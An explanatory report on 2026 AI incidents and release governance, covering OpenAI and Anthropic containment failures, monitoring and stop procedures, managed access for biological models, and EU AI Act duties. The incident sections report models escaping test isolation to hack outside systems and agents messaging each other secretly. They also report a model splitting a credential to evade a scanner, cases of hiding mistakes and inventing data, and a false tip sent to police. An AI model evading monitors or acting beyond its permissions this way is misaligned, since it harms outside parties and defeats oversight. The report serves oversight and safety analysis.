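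A developer can also use one model to help build the next, for example by having it write training code, grade the new model's answers or guard the new model's test environment. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, "including defending against other models" (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). A flaw in the first model could then weaken the checks on the second. Development may also speed up until reviewers can't keep pace. 刘 reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a speed limit on AI that helps to build its own successors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one.

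Finally, a few insiders could use abilities that nobody else has yet. An employee could use an unreleased hacking model to attack a competitor, and might face none of the filters and account checks that apply to customers. This concern is based on reasoning, since none of the 2026 cases below involves deliberate misuse by staff. But guarding against it takes little extra work, because a developer can run the same misuse filters on staff requests as on public ones.

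### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), they also hacked four services that OpenAI did not name.

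Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, says that the agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, left messages for each other on a shared internal service. They also reached the internet through this service. The service became unstable and stopped on 4 July, and OpenAI began treating the matter as a security incident the next day. The company disclosed the breach that month and published a full report on 26 August. Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, wrote independent reports.

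Before the breach, OpenAI mainly monitored staff use and frontier training runs, and did not cover every run that used tools. It now monitors all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned run was still on hold in mid-August.

### The Medicare portal

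After the breach, OpenAI reviewed older training and evaluation activity. In mid-August it found that on 18 June a model researching Australian healthcare costs had entered parts of a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the model had reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said it had also written files to an internal server, but investigators had not yet confirmed this. Neither side had evidence that the model had reached patient records.

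Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), a blog post that draws on Australian and US press reports, gives most of the dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The model enters the portal | 0 |
| Mid-August | OpenAI finds the activity | About 58 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible | 84 |
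| 11 September | The agency reads the email | 85 |
| 15 September | The agency tells Australia's signals intelligence service | 89 |
| 22 September | The agency first asks OpenAI for details | 96 |
| 24 September | The prime minister calls the incident a hack | 98 |

About two thirds of the 84 days passed before OpenAI knew that anything had happened, and better monitoring would address that part of the delay. For the other four weeks, OpenAI chose to finish its investigation before writing to the agency, and it now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The government then lost some time too, partly because the warning arrived in an inbox that staff checked once a day. A developer that sends such a notice should find the agency's security contact and confirm that somebody has read the notice.

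### The other published cases

On 16 September OpenAI published six more cases. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* reports that all of them arose in training or evaluation and included attempts to hide mistakes, invent data and act without permission. A month later OpenAI published four cases that involved financial, medical and government data. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated two of these critical but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened. By then the company had published 19 cases, most from May or June.

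The number is weak evidence of how OpenAI compares with its competitors, because a developer that searches its old records will find more incidents than one that doesn't, and will therefore look less safe.

Failures have also occurred when only staff were using a model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work alone on a problem for very long periods, which a few employees could access under monitoring. During one internal evaluation, staff told the model to post its results only to the company's chat system, but the benchmark's instructions were to post them on a public code-sharing site. To follow the benchmark's instructions, the model spent an hour looking for a way around its isolation, found one and posted the results publicly. Earlier models had given up when the isolation blocked them.

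In another case, a security scanner blocked the model because it detected a login credential. The model split the credential into two pieces that the scanner would not recognise, then rejoined them when it needed them. Each step could look acceptable on its own. OpenAI's tests before internal use had caught none of this behaviour because they were designed for models that stop sooner.

OpenAI withdrew staff access to the model and created new tests based on the failures. It also added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. The company published its account on 20 July, several weeks after restoring limited access.

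### The September pause

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent was searching for information as part of a training task. A mistake in the network settings gave the agent a narrow route to the internet, which it used to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitors noticed within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but staff took about two and a half hours to stop the job.

OpenAI already had a rule for serious alerts. Under its August procedure, simple detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If those find a likely breach of a critical boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. The teams have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false, and should pause the job if they can't. If this alert fell under that rule, the teams exceeded the 30-minute limit by about two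 hours.

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, while it investigated and blocked the route at two independent layers. It also had its strongest models attack the new defences. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that these models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines (software that imitates a separate computer), new paths to the internet, and ways to pass messages between isolated tasks. A developer that has never attacked its own isolation does not know how many such gaps it has.

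OpenAI now has two faster ways to stop a model. If a monitor detects that a research model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically. Staff can also halt any research job's output within 35 seconds of deciding to, through the central system described in OpenAI's *Control Room*. The automatic stop is probably the more important change, because most of the time in September passed between the alert and the order to stop.

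### Anthropic's incidents

Anthropic also searched its records, and The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* reports four incidents in which models reached the open internet during hacking evaluations. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfigured environment gave it a real connection. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs, and Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package. The same outside partner had built all four evaluations. Anthropic notified everyone affected.

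A wrong setting only partly explains the attacks. When Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the target was real, Mythos 5 still attacked, even though it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm. However, the models stuck to the exercises they had been given, worked alone and did not hide what they had done. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

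In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026), Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes a July case in which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic considered the overall impact minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

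Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and filling in a web form takes no hacking skill. A developer that restricts only its most capable models would miss cases like this one.

### OpenAI's three stages

On 18 November OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, its procedure for taking a model from training to release. The procedure divides what the Partnership on AI calls closed development into two stages, research and staff use, and requires a safety review of the model and its safeguards before the model moves to each new stage.

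| Stage | What the model can reach | Main protections | Checks before the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | An isolated environment without internet access | Isolation and monitoring | Tests of alignment and of how easy the model is to monitor |
| Staff use | The internet, internal chat, source code and company infrastructure | Alignment, misuse filters and monitoring | Broader safety tests, outside testing of the most capable models, and a review of warnings from staff use |
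| Release | Whatever customers connect it to | Alignment, misuse filters and investigation of suspicious accounts | – |

A model is aligned if it behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm, so it isolates models during research. 日本時事新聞 gives three more reasons for isolating them: models in research may not have finished their safety training, they take huge numbers of actions that no person looks at, and researchers sometimes run them on a larger scale than customers do. For example, OpenAI once had 10,000 agents work together on a famous mathematics problem about fluid flow.

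Isolation can't provide the same protection once staff use a model for ordinary work, because the work requires access. So before that step, OpenAI replays records of real coding sessions to see how the new model behaves in them, and tests for specific failures such as getting around security restrictions. It also checks whether the model's written reasoning reveals what the model is about to do, since a plan to cheat is easier to catch when it is written down. Staff get the same filters against cyber and biological misuse as the public, and by default an automatic reviewer sends risky coding actions back to the employee.

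This is a large change from May 2026, when the risk process in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covered internal use only "in some cases". It also follows advice from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, which had told OpenAI in its comparison of AI companies, *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), to assess the risks of internal use before broad access.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may examine the decision at each stage, and a board committee oversees the process. But under the 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's leaders can reject the group's recommendations, and the Institute wants the company to remove that power. This is the weak point in the process, because executives who expect to profit from a launch are poorly placed to judge whether to delay it.

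### Building a safety case

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, says that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument about risk like those that other safety-critical industries use. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and doubts that it can yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

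A simple hypothetical case for staff use might go like this:

1. The main claim is that employees can use the model without serious harm to anyone outside the company.
2. The claim depends on three others: the model rarely breaks restrictions, monitors notice when it does, and staff can stop it before it causes serious damage.
3. The developer supplies evidence for each, such as replayed sessions, planted incidents that the monitors should catch, and timed drills.
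4. Reviewers look for anything that would defeat the argument.

A reviewer at step 4 who had both timings from September should have rejected any argument that relied on people stopping a model in time. Staff needed two and a half hours to stop a job, while the long-running model had needed only one hour to find a way out of its isolation. These were different models in different environments, but the gap was large enough to rule out that argument. The main benefit of a safety case, even a rough one, is that it forces the developer to say which safeguard the argument depends on, so that somebody can test it.

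Anthropic's *2025 Pilot Risk Report* is an early example. It argues that the company's summer 2025 models posed no significant risk of sabotage, meaning autonomous actions that contribute to a later catastrophe. The report excludes threats in which people intend the harm, so it does not address intentional harm by insiders.

### How Anthropic's practice compares

The two companies now use similar methods, with different emphases:

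| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access | None in frontier training | Suspended for internal evaluations |
| Stopping a model | Automatic stop when a monitor detects internet access; other research jobs within 35 seconds of a decision | A classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person |
| Written safety argument | Working towards full safety cases | Published one on sabotage in 2025 |
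| Slowing down | Two pauses in 2026 | Moved a pretraining run from November to January |

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for aggressive attempts to probe or leave a test environment and acts before the model's command runs. This is better than stopping a job afterwards, because the September agent's question would never have left OpenAI's network. But the classifier can use only the information available at that moment, and a model may spread an attempt over several steps that look harmless. A monitor that follows whole sessions is slower but more likely to detect the pattern, so a developer needs both.

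Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic believed its guardrails prevented behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. The October report weakens that claim considerably.

### Practices for closed development

How much a developer needs to do depends on what the model can reach as well as what it can do. A music generator without tools still needs very little. For a model that can run code or use a network, the 2026 cases support five practices:

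- **Containment.** Train and test without live internet access wherever possible. Have a capable model attack the isolation before a major run, and check the settings of any environment that an outside partner built.
- **Review before internal use.** Treat the move from isolated research to staff tools as a release, with its own tests and written decision. Start with a few users.
- **Monitoring.** Cover training, testing and staff use, and follow whole sessions. Set a time limit after which staff must stop a job they can't explain, then rehearse it.
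- **Incident reporting.** Tell the owner of an affected system as soon as its identity is known, before the investigation ends. Let any employee propose an incident for publication, as OpenAI now does.
- **Outside evaluation.** Give independent testers access to unreleased models and incident records, with an agreed right to publish.

The first and third practices should apply to small models too, as the Haiku case shows. A developer can reserve the most expensive forms of the other practices for models that are good at hacking or will help build a successor.

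### Cost, secrecy and slower research

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* overstates this as a fifth of an advanced computing cluster. If running monitored models makes up half of a cluster's work, monitoring adds only 10% to the total. That is still a lot of money at OpenAI's scale. The running cost depends on use, so a small developer pays less, but the engineering work to isolate models costs about the same for a developer of any size. For a small developer, renting an environment that someone else has already hardened may be the realistic option.

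Secrecy can justify delaying publication, because a detailed report might expose an unrepaired flaw or confidential research, but it is a poor reason to delay privately warning the system's owner, who most needs to know about the flaw. Developers also worry about showing unreleased models to outsiders. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes one solution, in which staff from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises, under rules covering conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. However, OpenAI set up the programme voluntarily, and developers with something to hide would be the least likely to do the same.

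The most serious objection to pausing is that it slows research. OpenAI acknowledges "great cost and delays", and some of the delayed research was about safety, although the company moved that work to the new environments first. A developer that pauses alone may also fall behind one that doesn't. Still, the September pause was short. It lasted 11 days, while Australia waited 84 days for an email.

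Too much caution about staff use would also make it harder to improve safety. OpenAI discovered its long-running model's worst behavior only because employees were using it. When the company replayed some of the sessions that had gone wrong, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and those they missed were minor. OpenAI restored limited staff access, and in the several weeks before the July report it saw no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

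## Research releases and specialised scientific models

A university group that publishes a model usually wants other scientists to check the work and build on it. The Partnership on AI puts such releases in their own category, based on their purpose and limited usefulness, and its guidance for them is less demanding than for finished products. The lighter guidance suits most academic models because the groups that make them have little money for safety work and few people rely on the results.

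A model that isn't robust enough to be a good product can still be harmful. The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, has used its DNA models to design viruses that infect only bacteria and might one day treat resistant infections. Arc Institute's *Evo 2* (2026) reports that 16 of 285 tested designs worked. Although 94% of the designs failed, a laboratory that can test that many needs only a few to work.

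### Research licences

A research licence typically limits a model's use to non-commercial research, and it may also ban harmful uses or forbid recipients to pass the model on. In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, a proposal for the US non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), Carter and Butchello (2026) recommend stricter terms for riskier tools. They consider an ordinary open-source licence enough for the safest tools. For the top two of their four risk levels, the licence should forbid any further sharing, and developers could require a signature instead of a click to accept. No standard templates exist for biological models, so each developer must pay for its own legal advice.

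Many licences separate academic from commercial users, but this is a poor way to judge who is dangerous, since a malicious person may work at a university and a careful vaccine company would be excluded. Anyone can use a version of AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's protein structure prediction model, through a hosted service, but only people with an academic or other non-commercial affiliation can download the weights. EvolutionaryScale sells access to its protein model ESM3 and offers a smaller version for academic research. These rules protect the companies' revenue as well as safety.

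### When the category depends on intent

A research release can become available to people outside research. The weights of Meta's first LLaMA model leaked in 2023, after which anyone could run it, although Meta still intended it for research.

The risk of a leak grows with the number of recipients, just as the risk of someone getting past a filter grows with repeated attempts. If each recipient independently has a 1-in-1,000 chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak is 2% with 20 recipients and 63% with 1,000. Real recipients differ in how likely they are to leak, but sending weights to a few named laboratories is clearly a different kind of release from sending them to every academic who applies.

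OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 gave it more control, because it could stop before publishing the largest version. Once it published that version, GPT-2 needed the precautions for an open-weight release, whatever the reason for publishing it.

The Partnership's first test for a research release is whether the provider intends it to showcase research. Only the provider knows this, and even a sincere intention does not affect what other people do with the files. Evo 2, the latest of Arc's DNA models, easily passes this test, but it is also fully open, and people have downloaded it more than 100,000 times from Hugging Face alone.

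### What to ask of a small team

Universities produce the vast majority of publicly documented biological models, according to Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*. Many of these groups have no lawyer, security team or budget for running a model after the paper is out. A reasonable division would be:

| Task | Reasonable for a university group | Unreasonable without outside help |
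|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Discuss possible misuse with a biosecurity expert before training, and record the conclusion | Keep specialists in weapons and threats on staff |
| Testing | Check the hazards that the subject suggests, and publish the results | Spend a million dollars attacking the model |
| Documentation | Describe the training data, exclusions and known failures | Produce a full safety case |
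| Access | Ask for an institutional email address | Verify identity documents and project plans for every user |
| After release | Provide a contact address and publish warnings | Monitor use around the clock |

Even the approach in the middle column takes some effort. Carter and Butchello note that groups with few resources or high staff turnover can find it hard to maintain a simple registration process.

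A small budget limits what a group can do, but it doesn't reduce the risk its model poses. If a model needs one of the controls in the right-hand column, the group should find a better-equipped host or keep the weights private. Carter and Butchello want funders to offer free or cheap computing to developers who control access properly, which would make hosting realistic. US national laboratories told Carter and Butchello that the laboratories could already host very large models and verify users.

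### Narrow models with serious risks

A model trained only on biological data may be very good at a dangerous task, even though it can't write phishing emails or break into a network. Carter and Butchello give the example of a tool that predicts how deadly or contagious an emerging virus is. Vaccine developers need such predictions, and someone trying to design a more harmful virus could use them too.

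Their examples for each risk level show how little breadth says about danger:

| Risk level | Example | Who should get the full model | Who should get API access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2. Low | Covers many kinds of life, with no laboratory validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3. Medium | Designs variants of one virus used in gene therapy | Legitimate users with a reason | Identifiable, legitimate users |
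| 4. High | Trained on high-risk pathogens and validated with new experiments | Legitimate users with a specific project | Legitimate users with a reason |

The broadest model is rated level 2, below two much narrower models. Breadth can still raise a model's rating, as can new experimental data or the ability to produce designs unlike anything in nature.

Training compute is also a poor guide. Evo 2 took about 2.25 × 10²⁴ operations to train, about 2% of the threshold for frontier models in California and New York. Epoch AI thinks the availability and quality of data limit biological models more than compute does.

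A narrow model can also pose different risks when someone connects it to a general one. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that the combination may create risks that neither poses to the same degree alone. For instance, an agent could operate a tool that previously required a specialist. A research group should therefore consider what a capable agent could do with its model, even if the group has no plans to build such an agent.

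### Evo 2 and the missing viruses

The genome model Evo 2 was trained on 9.3 trillion base pairs of DNA. Its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include people, animals and plants, to avoid giving the public a tool for designing human viruses. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues report in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* that the model did badly on such viruses in their tests. When they tried to make it produce proteins from human viruses, the results were effectively random.

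The team then published the weights, code and training data, and warned that further training for a specific task might get around the exclusion. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, later found that further training restored a modest amount of the missing predictive ability. On one task, the model scored 0.6 after further training, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* found that excluded knowledge could return quickly in some cases, and concluded that filtering may not be very effective on its own.

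These results concern prediction, which is far from designing a working pathogen, so they don't show that Evo 2 is dangerous. But they mean a developer can't treat the exclusion as permanent, and the same is true of data filtering in language models. When *Nature* published the Evo 2 paper in March 2026, Arc repeated that the exclusion weakens the model on human viruses. This is true of the published model, but a modified copy may do better.

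The exclusion was still worth making because it had little downside for Arc and stops people who would only use the model as released. Arc also did much more checking than most developers in the field.

### How many biological models have safeguards

Epoch AI examined 1,196 biological models, nearly all released since September 2024, and found documented safeguards for about 38 of them (3.2%). More than half of those 38 were frontier language models such as GPT-5.2. Excluding frontier language models, about 17 models (1.4%) had documented safeguards. Of all the models examined, 2.5% had a documented risk assessment.

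Safeguards on biological AI tools are still about as rare as in an earlier survey, which found them on 3% of 375 tools. Epoch AI's *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* also put the share below 3% and reported that the most capable models tended to have more protection.

The 97% may include models that need no safeguard, such as one that predicts whether two harmless proteins bind to each other, and models whose developers took precautions without describing them in the paper. The figure therefore does not show that 97% of developers are negligent. Epoch used a language model to extract the information and then checked by hand every model for which it had recorded a safeguard, so it is more likely to have missed safeguards than to have recorded ones that don't exist. It did not assess whether the safeguards work. The share of high-risk models with effective protection would be more useful,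 but neither survey provides it.

Most of the models are at least partly open. About 46% come with their training data, 28% with training code and 23% with weights, while 3.8% are available only through an API. Withholding the weights of a small model achieves little if the developer publishes its code and data, because almost anyone could train a copy. Among the models whose training compute Epoch could estimate, the smallest needed roughly one day on a single processor. The largest cost millions of dollars to train, so withholding their weights is a real barrier.

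### Proposals for controlled access

Carter and Butchello propose stricter checks on users at each higher risk level. An institutional email address may be enough at level 2. At level 3, the developer might call the applicant or check an identity document, and look for publications or other signs of scientific work. At level 4, the developer would also verify the project, for example through grant documents or a colleague at the same institution.

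By this standard, Arc should at least have asked users to register before downloading Evo 2. The model resembles the level 2 example, and later laboratory tests of its designs could justify a higher level. But Arc released it almost a year before the framework appeared, and adding registration now would not affect copies already downloaded.

Microsoft and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science set up tiered access to data and tools from a study of weaknesses in the screening of DNA orders. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, plans to use managed access for its AI platform as one of several safeguards, along with data security and an automated monitor.

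Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, would control the data instead of the model. They sort data about pathogens into five Biosecurity Data Levels, according to how much it might help a model acquire dangerous abilities:

| Level | Main access rule |
|---|---|
| BDL-0 | No restrictions; this covers the vast majority of biological data |
| BDL-1 | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
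| BDL-2 | Verified identity |
| BDL-3 | Approval of the intended use |
| BDL-4 | Screening in advance |

For the top two levels, scientists would work in a trusted research environment, where they send their code to a secure computer that holds the data and only checked results leave it. The rules would apply to companies as well as to scientists with government grants, but only to newly created data. They would exempt pathogens in a significant ongoing outbreak, when fast sharing can save lives.

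If this works, developers could publish more models openly, because outsiders would lack the data needed to make them dangerous. But data that is already public would stay public. The levels are also based on the assumption that experimental data on what a virus does is more dangerous than its genetic sequence alone. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models already make useful predictions from sequences, and that they would have to revise the framework if this proves generally true. In *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, Judd (2026) proposes managed access for a wider range of American biological data, including data on people, crops and livestock.

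### Reproducibility and unequal access

Scientists object to restricting access, arguing that other researchers can't check a result without the model and data behind it. Most journals and many funders require authors to share both, so a group that restricts access may struggle to publish. Carter and Butchello reply that peer review and replication should count as legitimate reasons for full access. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) adds that data can meet the FAIR standard (findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable) and still have access controls.

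These replies are convincing if reviewers can get access quickly and the host keeps old versions available, but they would not help a scientist who waits months for permission. Committees that control access to human genetic data for the US National Institutes of Health have sometimes taken that long, which is why Bloomfield and colleagues want guaranteed deadlines and an independent appeal. Open release doesn't guarantee reproducibility either. Solaiman and colleagues point out that published code may not run if it depends on software libraries that only the developer has.

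The objection about unequal access is harder to answer. Checks for "legitimacy" favour people at famous, well-funded institutions over those at new or poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. Carter and Butchello suggest flexible criteria, human reviewers and free or cheap access. They also argue that a hosted model can reach more scientists than a downloadable one, because users don't need powerful hardware or much technical skill. But this only helps researchers whom the host admits, so the framework needs an appeal process, like the one Bloomfield and colleagues propose, for those wrongly rejected. Some scientists may also be reluctant to identify themselves, for fear that their research interests could make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation.

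In April 2026, somebody offered data on UK Biobank participants for sale on a Chinese e-commerce site, even though the biobank approves its users. *UK Biobank breach prompts the field of genomics to rethink open science* (2026) concludes that vetting institutions and researchers is not enough. UK Biobank suspended access and introduced limits on exporting files. The case supports giving even approved users access through trusted research environments rather than downloads.

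Much of this still has to be built. Yassif, a biosecurity expert at NTI, wrote in early 2026 that the organisation would next define its risk tiers clearly and develop a platform to demonstrate managed access.

### When to treat a research release as open-weight

A provider can determine a model's release type by looking at who will get the files. The purpose of the release and any legal exemption for research don't affect this classification.

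1. **List what outsiders will receive.** If they can only send requests to a hosted model, follow the practices for a restricted API. If they get the weights, or the code and data for a model they could afford to train themselves, continue.
2. **Check who can get it.** If anyone can download the files, or needs only to click a button or enter an email address, treat the release as open-weight.
3. **Plan for a leak.** If the recipients are few, named and bound by a signed agreement, ask what would happen if one of them published the files tomorrow. If the harm would be unacceptable, keep the files and offer hosted access or a trusted research environment.
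4. **Test for modification.** If a leak would be tolerable, the research practices are enough for a low-risk model. For a model in a hazardous field, base that judgement on a copy that testers have tried to make dangerous.
5. **Repeat the check** before adding many recipients, publishing new training data or connecting the model to an agent.

Evo 2 and the final stage of GPT-2's release count as open-weight at step 2. LLaMA might not have counted as open-weight, since Meta reviewed each application for access. But step 3 would have required Meta to plan for a possible leak before sharing the first copy, and the model did later leak.

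## What laws and official guidance require at each level

As of 6 December 2026, the European Union and California impose binding duties on providers of the most capable models, and New York will do so from 1 January 2027. China regulates public AI services and is drafting export controls on AI technology. US federal policy still consists of voluntary arrangements and bills that Congress has not passed. The EU, California and New York sort models mainly by training compute, and only the EU substantially reduces duties for open-weight providers.

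| Regime | Status on 6 December 2026 | What sets the level | Does release type matter? | Is internal use covered? | Who is exempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties for models since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | General usefulness, then compute above 10²⁵ operations or a Commission decision | Yes, below the systemic-risk level | In part | Models solely for scientific research; open-source models from some duties |
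| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Compute above 10²⁶ operations, then revenue above $500 million | Very little | Yes | Models under the threshold; smaller companies from most duties |
| New York's RAISE Act | Starts on 1 January 2027 | The same as California | Very little | Yes, in the published framework | Much the same as California |
| NIST AI 800-1 | Voluntary draft | Potential for misuse | Yes | Mainly theft of the weights | Not applicable |
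| US federal review | Voluntary | Classified tests of cyber capability | Not public | Not public | Models below an unpublished threshold |
| China's generative AI rules | In force since August 2023 | Whether the public in China can use the service | Yes | No | Research and internal use |

### The EU AI Act's two levels

Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose AI model is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 add a rough test, which a model meets if it took more than 10²³ operations to train and can generate text, speech, images or video. Evo 2 took over 20 times that many, but it generates DNA, so it would not normally count as general-purpose. The EU's rules for models therefore do not cover some of the narrow scientific models that most need attention.

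A provider that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market has four basic duties:

- keep technical documentation that regulators can request
- give companies that build on the model the information they need
- adopt a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the training data

These duties began on 2 August 2025, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Providers have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

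The second level is for models with "systemic risk", meaning those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes this once a model's training compute passes 10²⁵ operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks and can try to rebut the presumption. The Commission can also designate a smaller model, for example because a great many businesses use it.

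At this level, the provider must also test the model, including by deliberately attacking it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from intruders. Llama 3.1 405B is above the threshold for this level, and DeepSeek v3 is below it.

Compute thresholds become less reliable indicators of capability as training becomes more efficient, but the EU's lower threshold has remained more useful than the American one. It still covers many of the strongest models, though it also covers models that are no longer close to the frontier, such as Llama 3.1 405B from 2024.

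A set of amendments to the EU AI Act called the Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the rules for many "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027 or later. The National Law Review notes that the amendments did not postpone the rules for general-purpose models. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says they also gave a larger enforcement role to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models. The office gained its full powers to investigate and penalise on 2 August 2026, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

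### What an open-source licence changes

A provider of a free and open-source model below the systemic-risk level is exempt from the two documentation duties and, if it is based outside the EU, from appointing a representative there. It still needs a copyright policy and a summary of its training data.

To qualify for the exemption, the provider must publish the weights along with information about the model's architecture and use. Its licence must let anyone use, change and redistribute the model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model does not qualify if the licence allows only research use, or if it sets extra conditions for companies with a very large number of users, as Llama's licences have done. Charging for access also ends the exemption, though an optional paid service alongside a free download probably does not.

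The Partnership on AI treats a responsible AI licence, which bans harmful uses, as a baseline practice for advanced open-weight models. The Commission allows narrow, proportionate restrictions for safety, but a provider that bans a long list of uses could lose its exemption. Avoiding documentation is a poor reason to drop a sensible ban on fraud, so a provider in doubt should keep the ban and write the documents.

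No part of the exemption applies at the systemic-risk level. This is the right place to end it, because publishing a model's weights lets outsiders inspect the model but does not make it safer.

### Research and modified models

The Act does not apply to models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. It also excludes research and testing done before a model reaches the market. A university group that sends weights to a few laboratories under a research agreement has a good claim to the first exclusion. The claim is much weaker if the group publishes the weights for anyone to use, including companies, because research is then no longer the only purpose.

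Under the second exclusion, a closed research model that a company never plans to sell may stay outside the Act, even if it runs commands on the company's network. But once a company builds its own model into a product for customers, the model counts as being on the market. The Act's preamble states that systemic-risk models should always be subject to the relevant duties, so internal use of a very large model might not be exempt.

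A company that modifies someone else's model can become a provider itself. The Commission's guidelines set the line at one third of the compute that went into the original. For Llama 3.1 405B, whose size stays the same, that means a third of the original training tokens:

**15.6 trillion tokens ÷ 3 = 5.2 trillion tokens**

A hospital that fine-tunes the model on clinical notes will never come close to the compute threshold, and neither will someone who removes the model's safety training, because doing so takes very little compute. The rule spares thousands of small adapters from duties they could not manage, but compute is a bad measure of how much a modification changes the danger. The main protection is therefore the Partnership's advice to adapters, along with whatever tests they choose to repeat.

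### How the Code of Practice scales effort

The Commission's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, is a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply with the Act. Providers that don't sign have to demonstrate compliance by other means. The transparency and copyright chapters cover all general-purpose models, while the much longer safety and security chapter covers only models with systemic risk.

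Signatories to that chapter assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, they define tiers based mostly on what the model can do and describe the safeguards each tier requires. They run quick tests at set points during development and a full assessment before release, then send the AI Office a report on the model. Whether a provider has to do this work therefore depends on the compute threshold, but the amount of work depends on the model's capability. Providers write their own tiers and can disagree about where the boundaries belong.

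Release type matters because safeguards must withstand attacks such as jailbreaks and hostile fine-tuning, given how the provider plans to distribute the model. A filter on the provider's servers can meet this requirement for a model offered through an API, but not for one that users download.

The Code's security rules require signatories to protect a model's weights until they publish or securely delete them. A model is exempt if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. The exemption in METR's template comes from this one. The Code's wording is clearer, but it doesn't account for sabotage either.

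A provider can also do less for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the full process. It makes the comparison separately for each risk, and the new model has to meet three conditions:

1. The provider foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences.
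3. No known difference in design, behaviour, access or safeguards could be expected to raise the risk.

The provider must also know the reference model well, as it would if it had built the model itself. It can then skip the independent outside evaluation that the Code otherwise requires, and it does not have to publish a summary of its report.

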